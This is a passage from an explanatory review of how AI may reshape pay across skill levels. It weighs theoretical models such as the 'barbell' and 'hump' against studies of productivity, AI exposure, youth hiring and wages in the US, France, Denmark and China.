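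### The case for rebuilding middle-skill jobs

Autor is more hopeful about middle-skill workers in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024). In a passage that Ide and Talamàs quote, he argues that AI, unlike older software, can combine rules with experience to support "one-off, high-stakes decisions". People with some training, such as nurses, could then do some of the work now done by doctors and other highly paid experts.

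Autor suggests that AI could raise the pay of middle-skill workers relative to both experts, who would face more competition, and people without the training to use AI's advice. Wage gains plotted against skill would then form a hump instead of a U. He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast.

Autor's argument differs from Althoff and Reichardt's prediction in how much a person must know before AI is useful. In Althoff and Reichardt's equation, the least qualified always get the largest percentage gain from simplification. Autor's argument holds only if a nurse can do something with AI's advice that an untrained person cannot, such as notice when it does not fit the patient. If AI removes the need for that training too, many more people can do the job and its pay may fall, as inventory clerks' pay did after computers took over the expert part of their work.

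AI may also affect equally paid workers very differently. Althoff and Reichardt describe a 2025 model by Freund and Mann in which automation changes how much each task matters within an occupation. Suppose two consultants earn the same, one for writing excellent reports and the other for handling clients well. If AI writes the reports, the first loses an advantage and the second can spend more time on clients. This mechanism has no fixed shape across the skill range because the outcome depends on who is good at the remaining tasks. A chart of average wage growth by percentile could therefore hide large gains and losses. The model does not include simplification and treats workers' skills as fixed.

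### How far to train if the middle pays badly

*Training for Obsolescence?* comes closest to the popular image of a barbell, because intermediate skill can pay less than basic skill. Andrew Peterson's article assumes this dip in wages. It divides a skill such as coding into three brackets and gives each a fixed wage, with expertise paid the most. Basic knowledge has some value because it helps people use and check AI. Intermediate skill pays the same or less because AI does the same work, so Peterson calls this bracket a "substitution trap".

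At those wages, extra training that leaves a student in the same bracket does not raise their pay, and it takes time away from other skills. A student should therefore either train just far enough to become an expert or not train in that skill at all.

Suppose basic skill pays 30,000 a year, intermediate skill 25,000 and expertise 60,000. A student who stays at basic skill and spends all their time on other skills can earn another 40,000 from those, while one who trains to expert level can earn only 22,000 from them. Expertise is the better choice, at 82,000 against 70,000. If the expert wage drops to 45,000, an expert's total drops to 67,000, so a moderate change in one wage switches the best choice from full expertise to no training in this skill.

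The advice is risky because every future expert has to pass through the middle skill levels, and Peterson's model leaves this risk out. In this example, a student who gives up the same amount of time but fails to reach expert level earns 47,000. With the original wages, the attempt is worthwhile on average only if the chance of success is above about two in three.

The model also provides little support for Peterson's recommendation of universal digital literacy. In the model, basic knowledge takes no time to acquire, because a person who spends no time on the skill still receives the basic wage.

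A true valley is hard to sustain if people with intermediate skill can take basic jobs. Peterson suggests that certificates, pay-setting rules and other barriers could keep the brackets apart, but offers no wage data to show that they do. The article's survey doesn't test this, because it covered 20 educators' views on how AI would affect teaching. But the warning about stopping halfway can hold without a valley. If intermediate skill paid 32,000 in the example, stopping there would still be a mistake for anyone who gave up more than 2,000 in other earnings to reach it.

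### Whether people will keep the most complex tasks

The predictions of high pay for top experts mostly depend on the assumption that people will remain better than machines at the most complex work. Acemoglu and Loebbing build this into their calibration. Ide and Talamàs assume that AI always has less knowledge than the most knowledgeable person, and Peterson assumes that expertise continues to pay best.

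The assumption is weaker than it was a year ago. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

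AI has progressed further in mathematics. QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark. The best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent.

Neither test measures what it would cost an employer to use AI and check its work. But AI now solves mathematics problems that very few people can solve, while the best AI agent still fails on most of the freelance projects. How hard a task is for people is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, which is a problem for any model that uses one scale of difficulty for both.

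High earners may also be more exposed to automation than their skill suggests. Low pay helps protect simple jobs because automating them saves less. Experts are expensive, so they are protected only by their advantage over machines at complex work. If that advantage disappears, their tasks are among the most profitable to automate.

If AI took over the most complex tasks, people would move to simpler ones, which Acemoglu and Loebbing call high-skill automation. Skill matters less in simpler work, so the skill premium would shrink at every level and wages would grow most slowly at the top. In their calibration, a worker at the 90th percentile doing a task of complexity 0.9 could earn about 5.3 per cent more by moving up one percentile. If AI pushed that worker to a task of complexity 0.6, the gain would be 2.9 per cent.

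The U-shape would disappear, as it does under low-skill automation, but inequality between workers would fall instead of rising. Ide and Talamàs cite an extreme case from a 2018 textbook by Pancs, in which machines as capable as the most capable people eliminate inequality in labour income. Inequality in total income could still increase, because these results exclude what the owners of the machines earn.

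The table lists the assumption behind each prediction.

| Source | Assumption about AI | Predicted pattern of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Loebbing, AI scenario | Machines spread to simpler and more complex tasks, but people keep the most complex | Lopsided U in wage growth: weak at the bottom, strongest at the top |
| Acemoglu and Loebbing, high-skill automation | Machines take all tasks above some level of complexity | Wage growth falls as skill rises |
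| Ide and Talamàs, weaker autonomous AI | AI works alone and knows as much as an ordinary worker | Losses in the lower part of the range, gains in the upper part |
| Ide and Talamàs, stronger autonomous AI | AI works alone and knows as much as an expert, but less than the best experts | U in wage growth, lowest at AI's own level |
| Ide and Talamàs, non-autonomous AI | AI can only advise people | Largest gains for the least knowledgeable |
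| Althoff and Reichardt | AI lowers skill requirements, and people still do most tasks | Gains shrink as pay rises |
| Autor | AI's advice is most useful to people with some training | Hump: the middle gains on both ends |
| Freund and Mann | AI changes how much each task matters within a job | No fixed shape: workers with equal pay can diverge |
| *Training for Obsolescence?* | AI replaces intermediate skill, and the wage for each bracket is assumed | Barbell: intermediate skill pays no more than basic skill, and expertise pays most |

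## What has been measured since generative AI arrived

The first evidence on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) came from studies of output rather than pay. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more requests an hour. The less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents worked only slightly faster and gave slightly worse answers.

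### Output gaps within one job

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* lists ten studies of this kind. Seven found that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers, in customer support, advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing and taxi driving. The other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating, found that stronger performers gained more. In the consulting and entrepreneurship experiments, some people did worse with AI than without it.

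One popular explanation is that the later studies set harder tasks, on which skilled people get more out of AI. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* instead compares the tool's ability with each worker's ability at the task it takes over. Suppose a job consists of drafting and checking, and

output = √(drafting × checking)

The stronger worker scores 9 at both, and the weaker worker scores 4 at both. Each uses the tool for drafting only if it drafts better than they do.

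| Tool's drafting score | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 6.25 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 1.50 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 1.50 |

At first only the weaker worker uses the tool, and the gap in their output shrinks. Once the tool drafts better than both of them, the stronger worker's better checking makes the gap grow again. Experiments with an early and a later tool could therefore give opposite results for the same job. But the study measures inequality as a difference in output, while a skill premium is a ratio. In this example the ratio falls to 1.5 and stays there. It would rise back towards 2.25 if good drafting were a poorer substitute for good checking than it is in the formula.

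The example also assumes that people who draft better also check better, which is plausible for office skills. Among 1,618 Americans, the correlation between mathematical and verbal scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, was 0.61, and it was positive in every industry and occupation examined. If so, a tool that outperforms weak workers but not the best ones should narrow output gaps, as most of the experiments found. Those experiments tested models that are now well out of date, and a tool that also outperforms the best workers could have a different effect.

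These studies hold the job and its workforce fixed, so the higher output they measure may not lead to higher relative pay. Suppose a firm pays its support agents $5 for each request they resolve. A weak agent resolves two an hour and earns $10, while a strong one resolves four and earns $20. AI raises the weak agent's output to three an hour, but it also lets people with no experience do the work, which lowers the rate to $3.33. The weak agent still earns $10 and the strong one now earns about $13. The weak agent's pay has risen relative to the strong agent's, but not relative to the pay of cleaners, cashiers or anyone else outside the job. If the rate fell to $3, the weak agent would earn $9, less than before.

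The experiments are little help in detecting a barbell pattern. They compare people who already do the same job and usually divide them into just two groups, so a loss confined to the middle would not show.

### Who is exposed to AI

Studies of the wider labour market rely on AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. Some researchers have a language model rate each task, while others count how often users bring a task to a chatbot.

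*Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* (Monroe, 2025) reports that higher-paid American workers are more exposed to AI, although the pattern depends on how they use it. Routine work, by contrast, was most common in the middle third of the pay range and less common above it. If AI reduced pay in proportion to exposure, high earners would lose most, as under high-skill automation, and the barbell pattern would not appear.

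Exposure to AI rises with pay on the whole, but some of the old routine jobs are also highly exposed. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* that accounting, administrative and secretarial staff come first in a French ranking by economists at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris. Bank tellers, book-keeping clerks and receptionists also score high on American measures, while lawyers and financial managers score fairly low among jobs that can be done from home. So AI could continue to reduce demand for middle-skill clerks.

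Exposure also covers both tasks that AI takes away and tasks that it makes easier. Autor warns that an occupation's exposure cannot predict what will happen to its pay or employment, according to *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a summary of a CNBC report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He and Thompson argue that the effect depends on whether AI takes over the expert part of the job or the easy part.

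### Fewer young recruits

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

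Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

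The table compares employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. It uses firms that ADP has covered since 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation.

| Age | Difference in growth | Adjusted for graduate share |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
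| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the estimates for the youngest group are distinguishable from zero, and the adjusted estimate barely is. Whether to adjust is a matter of judgement. If young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. But if AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

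AI is only one possible cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) say the AI explanation for an earlier version of these results is flawed, and other critics point to the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the estimate, though their measure of sensitivity predates 2020. Jobs exposed to AI had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining relative to other jobs before ChatGPT's release. By November 2022 they had returned to about their 2018–2019 relative position, so the end of that boom does not fully explain the later decline.

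The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. In their summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The best evidence that AI caused some of it is that the losses are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, with no similar decline where people use it more as an aid.

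Some of these results do bear on middle-skill work. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed ones, and this split extended to workers up to age 30. In occupations where more than 70 per cent have a degree, exposure made much less difference, but young people's employment fell overall. Demand may therefore be falling for non-graduates in exposed jobs, many of them presumably clerks. But the fall in young people's employment in graduate occupations does not fit a barbell pattern, in which demand for advanced skill holds up.

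French records show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) compares hiring and departures across more than 1,500 occupations. Its main figures are reported in Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. This gap is smaller for older workers. Terminations have also fallen, and firms that report heavy use of AI employ no fewer people overall than one would expect from other firms. These findings concern contracts rather than wages, so they cannot show whether any level of skill now pays less.

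The result closest to a U-shape comes from Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum, who used the résumés of 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. They identified firms adopting AI by their job advertisements for people to integrate it. According to a summary by AI World, junior hiring at those firms slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing, and the slowdown was greatest for workers with mid-tier educational backgrounds. "Mid-tier" refers to the standing of the university, so the U-shape is among graduates. The pattern is also in hiring rather than wages, and firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that affect whom they recruit.

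### What has happened to pay

Any change AI makes to the return to skill should eventually appear in wages. In the ADP records, base pay has moved similarly in more and less exposed jobs. Reduced hiring of juniors could raise average pay and hide a fall for individual workers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at people who stayed with one employer. They found slightly slower pay growth in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay showed no clear link with exposure for young recruits, but rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older ones. Base pay excludes bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

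*AI and the US labour market*, TheNote's summary of a European Central Bank analysis, reports that employment growth in American occupations at high risk of replacement by AI fell further behind growth in low-risk ones between 2019 and 2025, again with no corresponding gap in wages. That period starts more than three years before ChatGPT, so it must include some changes that generative AI did not cause.

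In the most precise study of earnings, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations from office clerks to legal professionals. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers before and after chatbots arrived, including workers whose employers encouraged the tools and workers whose employers did not. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but little of that gain was passed on to them as higher pay.

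This is good evidence that chatbots had not changed the relative pay of Danish clerks and lawyers by 2024, but weaker evidence about the present, because models could do far less on their own in 2024 than they can now. The comparison also covers only occupations exposed to chatbots, so it would miss any effect on cleaners or carers who face new competition from displaced office workers.

The newest estimates by pay level come from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo Global Management. The paper compares 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring their exposure to AI from records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do. It estimates that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment.

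| Group | Estimated effect on real wage growth |
|---|---|
| All highly exposed occupations | −6.7% |
| Service workers | −24.3% |
| Lowest-paid quarter | −10.7% |
| Top earners | No significant effect |

Taken at face value, these figures contradict the barbell at its lower end, since workers with basic skills fare worst, and look more like the old pattern of skill bias. But only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed, as 凤凰网 points out, so each quarter of the pay range contains fewer than three on average. A single unusual occupation could produce the result for service workers. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute considers the sample too small to be convincing. He adds that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other kinds of labour, so pay in exposed jobs would fall behind partly because pay elsewhere had risen. Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence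 yet that AI has significantly affected pay in any industry or group.

The credit insurer Coface reports that pay has come under pressure in junior and mid-level roles at firms exposed to AI, while senior pay has held steady or risen. This pattern also favours senior staff, with no sign that the most basic roles are doing better than mid-level ones.

Evidence from China points the other way. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, collected about 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They asked five language models to rate how exposed each occupation was, and worked out the average exposure of each neighbourhood's vacancies. They then compared advertised pay before and after ChatGPT in 1,383 neighbourhoods, ranked by their exposure in 2018:

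log pay = β × (exposure in 2018 × after 2022) + neighbourhood effect + year effect + controls

The estimate of β is −0.151, which means that advertised pay in neighbourhoods with exposure one standard deviation higher fell by about 14 per cent relative to other neighbourhoods. The relative fall was about 17.5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant.

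He and colleagues conclude that AI is hurting the most educated workers. In their data, exposure to AI is associated with higher pay where employers ask for little education and lower pay where they ask for a lot. If that is right, the return to advanced skill is falling, whereas a barbell pattern would require it to rise. However, the method could not have detected a barbell, because it fits only a linear relationship between education and the effect of exposure.

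There are also good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT, as the government was tightening regulation of technology firms. He and colleagues control for this only through each neighbourhood's share of information technology vacancies. A neighbourhood's average advertised pay can also fall because employers there advertise different jobs. The regression behind the education result implies that an extra standard deviation of education roughly triples pay, which isn't believable. The education effect was not statistically significant when He and colleagues tested it with their before-and-after design.

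### Experience is not the same as skill

Most of these labour-market studies sort workers by age, seniority or their occupation's exposure to AI, and none ranks them by a direct measure of skill such as a test score. The table shows how much this matters for two 23-year-olds, one a programmer with a good degree and the other an accounts clerk who left school at 18.

| Workers sorted by | Programmer | Clerk |
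|---|---|---|
| Age or experience | Bottom | Bottom |
| Schooling | Near the top | Lower middle |
| Average pay in the occupation | Upper part | Lower middle |
| AI exposure | High | High |

If employers stop hiring young workers, including trainee programmers, a chart of employment by age shows a loss at the bottom, which is easy to mistake for a fall in the return to basic skill. A reader who classes trainee professionals as intermediate-skilled could take the same chart as proof that intermediate skill has lost its value. In a chart by schooling, the programmers' lost jobs would appear as a loss for advanced skill.

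In the ADP data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by 10 per cent in less exposed occupations, which is hard to reconcile with a general fall in demand for basic skill. The figures suggest that inexperience has become more of a handicap in exposed work, whatever skill the work requires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books and complements knowledge that comes from practice. Consistent with this, employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on practice. But young workers' employment is no longer clearly related to book knowledge once the researchers adjust for the share of graduates.

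A slow labour market could produce some of the same pattern without any change in the value of skill. Hiring and dismissals have both fallen in the United States since 2022. When firms keep their staff but hire fewer people, those who don't yet have a job suffer. Occupations exposed to AI may be hit harder because more of their recruits start work after university, at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree, where entry ages differ less.

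Wage data may also miss a fall in demand, because employers seldom cut wages and may reduce vacancies first. Suppose an exposed job pays $30 an hour, the alternative pays $20, and a newly trained applicant's chance of getting the better job drops from 80 to 65 per cent. The expected gain from training falls from $8 an hour to $6.50, or by almost a fifth, but wage data would not show this because the better job still pays 1.5 times as much as the alternative.
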